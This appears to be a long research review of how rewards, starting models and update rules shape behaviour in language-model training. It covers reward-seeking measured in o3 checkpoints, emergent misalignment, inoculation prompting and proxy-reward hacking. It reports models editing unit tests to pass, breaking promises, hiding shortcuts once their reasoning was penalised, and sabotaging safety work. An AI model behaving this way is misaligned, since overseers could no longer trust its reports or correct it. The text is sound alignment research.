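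An exact optimizer must return a model that always flatters if the reward includes the extra 0.1. Without it, every level of flattery is equally good, so the training method and starting model determine how much the model flatters.

The Price equation doesn't distinguish these cases, because both appear in the selection term, but an intervention can. Researchers could add flattery to a response, leave the answer unchanged and check whether the score rises. Soubki and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of some male widowbirds and found that those males mated more. They present long tails as a hitchhiking trait, but changing only the tail changed mating success, so selection seems to reward long tails directly. Their other example fits hitchhiking better. Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations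 the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

Researchers have built some models by directly rewarding the trait being studied. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one that exploits systematic biases in reward models and conceals that it does so. It reproduces a model from an earlier exercise in which four teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective. The training was designed to produce this behavior, so explaining it doesn't require a bias in the optimizer.

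A reward can also favor a trait that no one intended it to favor. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass from a judge model to the model it scores. In one set of Llama runs, the trait moved in the judge's direction in 40 of 42 combinations. In some Qwen runs, a measure of alignment tracked during training reversed from +0.26 to −0.38, but the trait still transferred. Measuring alignment only at the start would therefore have been a poor guide to the whole process.

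When developers can measure a trait, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. This changes the implemented objective, and the penalty works only as well as the measurement does.

### Reward, starting model and update rule in one formula

A trait's correlation with reward is not enough to predict whether the trait will spread. The ratio ω combines the effects of the reward, the model and the optimizer, and separating them takes one more step.

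As before, a small gradient step that raises response y changes the log-probability of response z by about η(g_y · g_z). A policy-gradient update combines many such steps, each multiplied by the advantage A(y). Substituting the total into the Price equation gives, for a trait measured from the text,

ΔT ≈ η · E[A(y) · s(z) · (g_y · g_z)],

where the average is over independent draws of y and z from the current policy.

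The advantages come from the reward, and the gradients depend on the current model, which is the starting model in the first step. Plain gradient descent multiplies the two, while Adam or natural policy gradient would combine them differently.

This choice can reverse the result in the flattery example. In one version, every response has its own logit, the 30% of responses that are correct and non-flattering are a single common answer, and all the others are rarer wordings with a probability of 1% each.

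| Update | First change in flattery, per unit of step size | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | +0.060 | 50% |
| Plain policy gradient | −0.013 | 0% |

In both rows, flattering responses are more likely to be correct. The results differ because plain policy gradient favors the most common correct response (the rich-get-richer effect), and that response happens not to be flattering.

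Both rows count as hitchhiking under Soubki and colleagues' definition, one positive and the other negative. To learn how much of a change in a real model the reward correlation explains, researchers would have to compare the measured selection with the covariance between advantage and trait. Like the three-answer model, the table can't be used to predict what AdamW would do in a language model.

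### Trait Selection Decomposition and toy scaling laws

Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced the Trait Selection Decomposition framework in December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains that it quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The Price equation gives the size of a change, and the decomposition is meant to identify its cause so that developers can act on it. The researchers tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They hope that numbers will give people a common basis for testing arguments that are still mostly qualitative.

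A reward-seeking model chooses actions because it expects a grader to reward them, even against the wishes of users or developers. The framework predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training will favor reward-seeking because it is a strategy that works in many environments.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. It divides responses into those that use reasoning about the reward and those that use task-specific skills. In this model, each approach improves with use and can eventually reach a perfect score. Learning in one environment partly carries over to similar ones.

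A simplified calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose one response in 1,000 reasons about the reward, and these responses succeed 10 percentage points more often than the others. If each training step adds the current difference in success rate (initially 0.10) to the log-odds of reward-seeking, these responses would make up half of the total after about 69 steps. But ordinary skill also improves during training. If this improvement halves the difference every 20 steps, reward-seeking responses make up only 1.8% of the total after 200 steps.

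When the same 200 steps are divided among four environments, ordinary skill in each improves a quarter as fast, so the difference takes 80 steps to halve. If the habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully between environments and ordinary skills don't, all four environments strengthen the same habit, and its share ends at 93%.

In *Physics of RL*, a habit that started out rarer could still take over if training was varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it took over and those where it did not was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. For reward-seeking to take over this way, it must have an advantage on average and transfer at least as well as the specific skills. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that skill gained one way never helps the other. A reader objected that the analysis leaves out the effort each approach takes. If reasoning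 about the reward only helps an AI that already has the local skill, improving that skill directly may be an easier way to raise the score.

In these calculations, the starting model sets the initial share of each habit. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) similarly predicts a model's motivations from how well a pattern of thought leads to its own selection and how likely that pattern was beforehand. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training. The reward can't determine which of these motivations a model acquires.

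### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and the developers prefer another (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks.

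The documents described what people and graders prefer but not how a model behaves, so that the models couldn't imitate the behavior. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

The researchers also had to give the two sides opposite preferences. When they described only one side's preference in early trials, models inferred that the other side shared it, so a switch in style could have been a response to either side.

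If R₁ is how often a style appears when the grader prefers it, and R₂ how often when the grader prefers the alternative, the measure is

log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive value means the model favors the grader. The method was usually right about models that the researchers had trained to please a known party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four tests.

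They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was part of training o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over each of the other three rose during the run. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to invented documents. The rise was clear in two of the four tests the researchers examined most closely, and results were mixed in the other two.

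Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to succeed. In the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

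| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% rate is close to its rate before fine-tuning, so the documents did not make it dishonest. But it mostly kept its promise when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because all of them mentioned honesty. The checkpoints differed in the same way in a test where the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences.

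Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that all the checkpoints come from one run of one model family. For each pairing with the grader, they estimate a probability of 1.000 that the average coding gap rose between the early and late checkpoints. That estimate accounts for uncertainty from sampling the models' answers, but not for variation between training runs. A second run with another seed might not show the same rise, since changing the seed alone changed the result in the hint experiment.

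Reward-seeking grew during the run, but the measurements don't show why. The checkpoints share a starting model, so the starting model alone can't explain a change between them, although it may have determined which habits could grow. To test whether the reward selected for reward-seeking, one could check whether responses that reasoned about the grader scored higher than other responses to the same training prompt. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence of this kind from Claude Fable 5, whose training reward fell when Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of the grader.

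Redwood Research had trained two models to cheat on coding tasks by rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests, and both learned to edit the tests. After this training, the average shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists on short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The rewards favored gaming the grader in both cases, which probably explains why both shifts grew. The larger increase in gpt-oss-120b suggests that the starting model matters too, but the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company.

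No one has repeated the o3 run with a different update rule.

### A null result on Olmo 3

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The effect did not appear.

This null result counts against the idea that such training always makes a model more reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about o3, because Olmo 3 and o3 differ in their starting weights, data and training. The method can also fail to detect a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the recipe didn't suit it. A useful check would be to train Olmo 3 to please the grader and run the same test on it. If the test detected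 reward-seeking in that model but not in the published ones, the null result would be much stronger.

### Traits that predate reinforcement learning

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, causes many of the safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models. The paper examines three traits that appeared in a version of Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, but not in other models: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

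Removing examples that showed an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly badly. To find out why, Engels and Nanda varied the teacher, the model that writes the responses used for fine-tuning. For some small sets of prompts, having another teacher write the responses removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher.

The data passed on these traits from the teacher in a form the filter didn't detect, and no reward was involved. If reinforcement learning comes next, its starting model already has these traits. A record of the reinforcement learning run therefore needs to include a measurement from before the first step. Otherwise, an inherited trait may look like one that the reward selected.

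### The penalty on Gemini's reasoning

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described an accident with a more obvious cause. Google had unintentionally applied one training run's penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

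If that share is out of all shortcuts, a 61% fall in mentioned shortcuts would raise it to about 24% even if the number of unmentioned ones stayed the same. The rest of the increase would have to come from more unmentioned shortcuts.

Much of the selection here came from the implemented objective. A model can avoid a penalty for writing about shortcuts by giving them up or by using them without mentioning them. If shortcuts help it pass the task's checker, hiding them earns more reward, so an exact optimizer would also hide them. If honest work passes just as often, the two solutions earn the same reward, and the outcome depends on the starting model and the path of training. Google's figures don't show which case applied. Repeating the run with a different optimizer would be informative only in the second case, because in the first, any method that maximizes the reward well enough should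 reach the same solution.

Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Written reasoning can also be a poor record for other reasons. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that in tests, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes wrote its reasoning as if for an audience, and once included the words "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo found much less misbehavior than in earlier models but was less confident in that result, because the model also mentioned far more often that it might be in a test.

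## Tests of why narrow fine-tuning changes broad behavior

The best-studied unintended effect of supervised fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

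At least two kinds of model fit this training data. One writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before, while another behaves maliciously in general, including by writing insecure code. The data contain only code, so the loss doesn't determine which kind training should produce. This makes emergent misalignment a useful test of how models acquire values.

Most studies have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the thresholds substantially shifts the rate of misalignment measured on the same answers. Rates are therefore only worth comparing within a study.

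### Why the broad solution can be easier to reach

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) obtained a narrow solution by adding a KL penalty that discouraged changes to the model's answers outside the training domain. They compared it with the broad solution on efficiency, meaning how much the loss falls for a weight change of a given size, and on stability, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights are slightly disturbed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that the broad solution is much easier to achieve by these measures.

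A made-up model with two weights shows how efficiency can decide the outcome. The weight g is a general tendency to give harmful answers, and m affects only medical questions. The harmfulness of an answer is a·g + m for medical questions and a·g for all others, where a is how strongly the starting model responds to g. Both weights start at 0, and training on bad medical advice pushes a·g + m to 1. The table shows how harmful the answers to other questions become.

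| Strength of the general tendency (a) | Gradient descent | Sign rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

All six models fit the medical data perfectly. When a is 3, fitting the data by changing g alone would take a third of the weight change needed with m alone, so most of the harm spreads beyond medicine. A penalty on harm outside medicine would lead to g = 0 and m = 1, which fits the medical data equally well, but neither rule reaches that solution without the penalty.

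Exactly minimizing the original loss would not favor any of these solutions over the others. Efficiency is a property of the loss landscape around the starting weights, and it affects the result only because gradient methods tend to stop at solutions close to where they started. The finding that the broad solution is efficient therefore doesn't separate the starting model's influence from the optimizer's. In the table, changing the starting model has a larger effect than changing the rule, but that depends on the example's values of a.

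Developers can also use the training data to make the narrow solution easier to reach. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested four methods, including a KL penalty, for preventing broad misalignment while still allowing the narrow kind (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*). The best method overall was mixing in ordinary instruction examples, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them.

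### Twenty-nine learning schedules

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different training path could reach a better-aligned solution without any penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during a run. Some schedules lowered the rate along a smooth curve, with or without restarts, and others cycled it up and down.

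In some pairs of runs, one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest alignment gap between such runs was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the 24 standard questions, but only 1.5 to 4.1 points on sets of 200 and 320 questions. When scores are noisy, the largest of many differences tends to be big, so the gap on the 24 questions is probably mostly noise. Training loss predicted much of the variation in alignment. Models with lower loss were generally less aligned, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment on the 320 questions.

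This null result counts against the idea that emergent misalignment is an accident of one particular schedule. It is a weaker test of the training path in general, because every run used LoRA on one model and one dataset, and only the size of the steps varied. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had nearly identical loss curves, so those runs may have followed almost the same path. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may have ended at the same minimum, or at several that all produce misalignment.

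The measure could also miss a narrow solution. It counts a run as better only if its training loss is lower, so a run with slightly higher loss but much better alignment would not count as better. If narrow solutions are less efficient, a short run that found one would probably produce that result.

In a related setting, *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness after fine-tuning on selected harmless-looking examples rose as the learning rate increased above 0.00005, then leveled off. The higher rate may only have made the model learn more from the examples, a confound that Zhang and colleagues avoided by comparing losses.

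### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

A larger change to the training method does produce a different result. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA and, separately, by updating all its weights, using the same data, starting weights, batch size and number of steps. The table shows the share of answers that were coherent and misaligned.

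| Training data | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The insecure-code rates combine four seeds, while the medical ones come from a single seed. Full fine-tuning used twice LoRA's learning rate, but the difference for insecure code remained when both used the same rate, optimizer and training code. The fully fine-tuned model also ended with a higher training loss, so it might simply have learned less. To check this, Drake and Eberstadt lowered its learning rate until its loss matched LoRA's. It then gave 6 misaligned answers out of 800, compared with 2 from a model trained on secure code. (LoRA was not fully consistent either. One of its five seeds showed no emergent misalignment.)

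Within LoRA, the rate fell as the rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn a separate solution for insecure code, so it uses a general tendency the model already has, while a larger adapter can learn the narrow solution.

The rank-64 adapters also reached lower training losses than the rank-1 adapters, so in this comparison the models that fitted the bad data better were less misaligned. Across Zhang and colleagues' schedules, lower training loss went with more misalignment. Training loss alone therefore can't predict how far misalignment spreads, even among LoRA runs on models of the same family and size.

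Restricting weight changes with LoRA can act like a change of optimizer, even though LoRA is not an update rule. The comparison is good evidence that the training method can determine whether the solution is narrow or broad when everything else stays the same. However, this applies to one kind of data, since bad medical advice caused broad misalignment under both methods. It may also apply only to large models, since LoRA on insecure code produced misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank in the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

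### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the general tendency in a model that nobody had fine-tuned to misbehave. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in internal activity reflects the change in how the speaker was described. Across medicine, finance, sports and code, these differences lay in strongly overlapping sets of directions.

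Removing those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior. Nadaf's measure of how well it had learned that behavior fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The result is strong evidence that directions present before fine-tuning carry the broad behavior, but it doesn't show that training used them even though a narrow solution was available.

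Preventing the weights from changing along the same directions had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the restriction. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model's activity away from a similar direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from about 19% to 28%. According to Nadaf, they explain the increase as the optimizer compensating for the steering.

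Nadaf found that the curvature of the loss along the general direction was about seven times as high as along random directions. This also complicates the stability argument, because the curvature should be unusually low if training favored that direction for its flatness. High curvature fits the efficiency argument better, since it means that a small weight change has a large effect. But Nadaf measured curvature around the original model, whereas the stability comparison concerns the solutions that training reaches.

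Zhang and colleagues found that the starting model's activity also predicts which questions will be affected. They recorded this activity on each test question before fine-tuning, reduced it to 150 numbers, and fitted a second model to predict from those numbers how harmful the answer would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation between questions, and activity from the pretrained model worked about as well as activity from the chat model.

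The questions themselves may explain part of this. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had a language model rate how much room each prompt leaves for a coherent but harmful answer. After fine-tuning, prompts with more room had higher misalignment rates. For example, a question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarize a math passage. The predictions also concern models that had already become misaligned, so they are evidence about where misalignment appears rather than why it spreads.

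### Which features of the data spread

Askin and colleagues separated the topic of a prompt from its task, such as giving advice or writing a summary. They built a dataset covering three topics and four tasks, fine-tuned a model on harmful responses from one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. A model trained on harmful medical advice would therefore tend to produce harmful responses more often when giving financial advice than when summarizing medical texts.

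Another experiment distilled a misaligned teacher into a student using harmless prompts. In the on-policy version, the student writes its own responses and the teacher only scores the tokens. The student became misaligned, more so than with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. On-policy sampling preserves old abilities in many experiments, but it didn't preserve alignment here because the teacher's scores passed on the misalignment.

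Superficial features of the data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but response length explained most of this effect. When the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the content, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

### Reframing the training prompt

Betley and colleagues included a control dataset with the same insecure code, but in which the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The loss is computed on the same target text in both datasets, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause of the broad misalignment.

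Nadaf found a trace of this difference in the first step of Adam. For 69% of the groups of test prompts, a step on insecure code shifted the model toward misaligned answers more than a step on the educational version did. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared, and a step on ordinary chat data pointed more closely toward misaligned answers than either. After 375 steps, the educational models gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure-code models (1.8% to 5.2%), so the first step was a poor predictor of which dataset would do more harm.

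Reframing also reduces broad misalignment in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it in environments where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, this wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

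According to *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025), permitting a behavior in the training prompt limits its spread to other prompts because training then has to change the model less. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time by default and 70% when the prompt permits it, and training raises the rate under the training prompt to 90%. Training has to add 80 percentage points if the prompt doesn't permit cheating, but only 20 if it does. If the whole increase carried over to ordinary prompts, the model would cheat on them 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second.

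Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, give a mathematical version of this argument. It assumes an exact optimizer, one that reaches the greatest possible agreement with the reward or labels, which they treat as a rough approximation. The argument also requires a separate assumption about how much of the change carries over to other prompts, since the objective doesn't determine that.

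In practice, the change carries over unevenly. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data. On standard questions, the models were almost never misaligned. When the questions came with an educational framing like the one in training, the rate averaged 7.1%. (GPT-4o models barely showed this effect.)

Diluting the bad data gave a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations looked aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. The model's harmful behavior covers many topics but appears mainly when the prompt resembles the training data, so it has learned neither of the two simple solutions.

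The source of the training responses also affected the result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, using either its own responses or another model's. When they repeated the inoculation prompt in the test, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% of the time after training on the other model's. They approximated on-policy training with supervised fine-tuning, so this is only indirect evidence about why inoculation worked so well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

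### Training on beneficial behavior

Good behavior can spread the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., OpenAI, 2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard data. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

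In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a coding test that tempts models to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

To test whether the conversations or the rewards were responsible, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. This produced no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, while the beneficial rewards produced gains on seven, so the gains depended on the reward as well as the prompts. Refusals also rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, but the gains remained on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused.

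They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.31, compared with 0.35 for a model that had not had the reinforcement learning. On a general misalignment test, its score fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. Medical performance fell by a similar amount in both models, but only the comparison model became much worse elsewhere, as if training had changed the constant a in the two-weight example. However, the comparison model was trained without any reinforcement learning, so any long reinforcement learning run might have had this effect.

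### Weighing the starting model, the update rule and the data

Drake and Eberstadt's table allows a rough comparison of the effects of data and training method. Switching from insecure code to bad medical advice raises the misalignment rate by about 22 percentage points under either method. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA raises it by about 3 points on either dataset. But the rate under LoRA is ten times the rate under full fine-tuning for insecure code, and almost the same for medical advice. This ratio may matter more to a developer who worries about rare harmful behavior.

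Neither the data nor the training method alone can explain the broad changes. Identical insecure code led to different behavior under LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the effect of the method depended on both the data and the size of the model. The starting model seems to determine which broad tendencies fine-tuning can easily bring out. The data then make some of them useful for lowering the loss, and the training method affects whether the model uses them or learns something narrower.

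The schedule tests changed the size of the steps and the LoRA tests changed which weight changes were possible, so neither isolated the update rule itself. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Muon reached flatter solutions than AdamW, and that models trained with Muon followed general instructions better after fine-tuning on each of four datasets. Flatness predicted instruction following better than loss did. These results concern how much general ability survives narrow training, and they don't show that Muon would also preserve alignment. If the broad misaligned solution is the more stable one, as Soligo and colleagues found, an optimizer that favors flat solutions could make emergent misalignment more likely.

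## Alignment arguments that assume an exact optimizer

Several influential arguments about AI risk assume either that training is an exact optimizer or that the trained model always chooses the best action for whatever goal it has. Evidence about GRPO or AdamW can refute the assumption about training, but we can learn little from it about how well a trained model pursues its own goals.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

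With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning aims to maximize

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward, π_ref is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write the rewards in terms of π*. The objective then becomes β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Only the last term depends on the policy being trained, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

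Suppose a model gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies 0.9 by e⁰, which leaves 0.9, and 0.1 by e², which gives about 0.74. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.55 and 0.45, so the second answer should rise from 10% to about 45%.

This objective has a single best policy for each prompt, unlike a plain reward for correctness. An exact optimizer would therefore reach the same answer probabilities whatever its update rule or seed. The starting model would still matter, because π_ref is part of the formula.

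Missing the optimum lowers the score only a little, though. The starting policy gives the second answer 10% of the time and scores 0.100 on the penalized objective, while the optimum gives it 45% of the time and scores 0.247. A policy that gives it 30% of the time scores 0.223, so it gets 84% of the possible gain in score with only 57% of the change in frequency. Two runs with similar scores can therefore behave quite differently.

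### How DPO follows from the formula

DPO comes from solving the same formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The derivation also needs a model of how people choose. It assumes that a rater prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Both rewards contain the same β log Z, so it cancels in the subtraction. Putting the model being trained in place of π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

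−log σ(β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β log[π(z)/π_ref(z)]).

In the two-answer example, the rewards differ by 1, so raters should prefer the second answer 73% of the time. With unlimited judgments in that proportion, the loss is lowest when the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's has grown by a factor of e², from 0.11 to 0.82. This gives the same probabilities as before, 0.45 for the second answer and 0.55 for the first.

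Real datasets usually contain one judgment per pair. If that judgment favored the second answer, the observed preference is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows. An exact optimizer with separate logits would push the second answer toward 100% for any β. In this case, only stopping early keeps the model near its starting point, so exact optimization would remove the protection the KL penalty was meant to give.

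The loss also allows the likelihood displacement described earlier, in which both compared responses become less likely. A network that uses the same weights for all responses may be unable to represent π*.

### How close reinforcement learning gets

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far a policy moves toward the optimum when the reward changes. They retrained copies of a reward model to give more or less credit for features such as headers, lists and closing summaries. They then trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 more steps with each of eight edited reward models and a control, for a total of 54 runs.

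In their theory, both early in training and at the optimum, a feature changes in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, as in the selection term of the Price equation. The constant of proportionality is 1/β at the optimum. Early in training, it is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps and doesn't depend on β.

In the two-answer example, their formula for the path between the two implies that natural policy gradient raises the log-odds of the second answer by (1 − e^(−βt))/β, where t is the step size times the number of steps.

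| Training time (t) | Second answer, β = 0.5 | Second answer, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 44.8% | 99.7% |
| Limit | 45.1% | almost 100% |

A tenfold change in the penalty coefficient β has almost no effect early in training, though it determines the outcome later. When a developer uses β to restrain a short run, most of the restraint may therefore come from the run's short length.

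Wang and colleagues found that the initial response indeed didn't depend on β, but it leveled off at about half of what 1/β implies. In one experiment, the long-run response to a larger credit for a feature looked as if training had added a hidden penalty of 0.003 to 0.007 on top of the 0.005 set in the code.

The covariances predicted the changes much better than the optimum did. They gave the right direction for all 20 changes where the forecast had the same sign in all six starting policies, and they accounted for 82% of the standardized change after 200 steps. These figures exclude two of the eight edits, under a rule fixed in advance, because many responses in those runs grew until they hit the length limit. So the formula for the optimum helped predict which way a policy would move, but it overstated how far.

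### Reward gaming without an optimum

Results about optimal policies also underlie the worry that a model will exploit flaws in its reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes the formal definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a proxy reward is hackable if it scores one policy strictly above another that is strictly better by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can mix responses in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

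The definition compares any two policies, so it doesn't need an optimizer. Here is a made-up example with three responses.

| Response | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy and the true reward rank the responses in the same order. But a policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time earns 0.6 on both, while a policy that always gives B earns 0.5 on the proxy and 0.9 on the true reward. The proxy is hackable because switching from B to the mixture raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

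*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies rewards built from several components, uses a narrower definition. Under it, a combined reward is hacked only if every policy that maximizes it is strictly worse, by the true reward, than some other policy. The example above would not qualify, because always giving A maximizes both rewards.

An inexact optimizer could therefore do harm here that an exact one would not, so dropping the assumption of exact optimization doesn't always make a flawed reward safer. If the network's weights tie A and C together so that they can only rise in a 3 to 2 ratio, training that starts at B will move toward that mixture and lose a third of the true reward.

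### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied a case where stopping early does help. In their model, people value several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the proxy omits at least one of them. They gave conditions under which optimizing the proxy indefinitely drives true utility arbitrarily low.

Suppose a cleaning robot divides ten units of effort between cleaning floors and taking care not to break things. The true utility is the logarithm of floor effort plus the logarithm of care effort, and the proxy includes only the floor term.

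| Effort on floors | Effort on care | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
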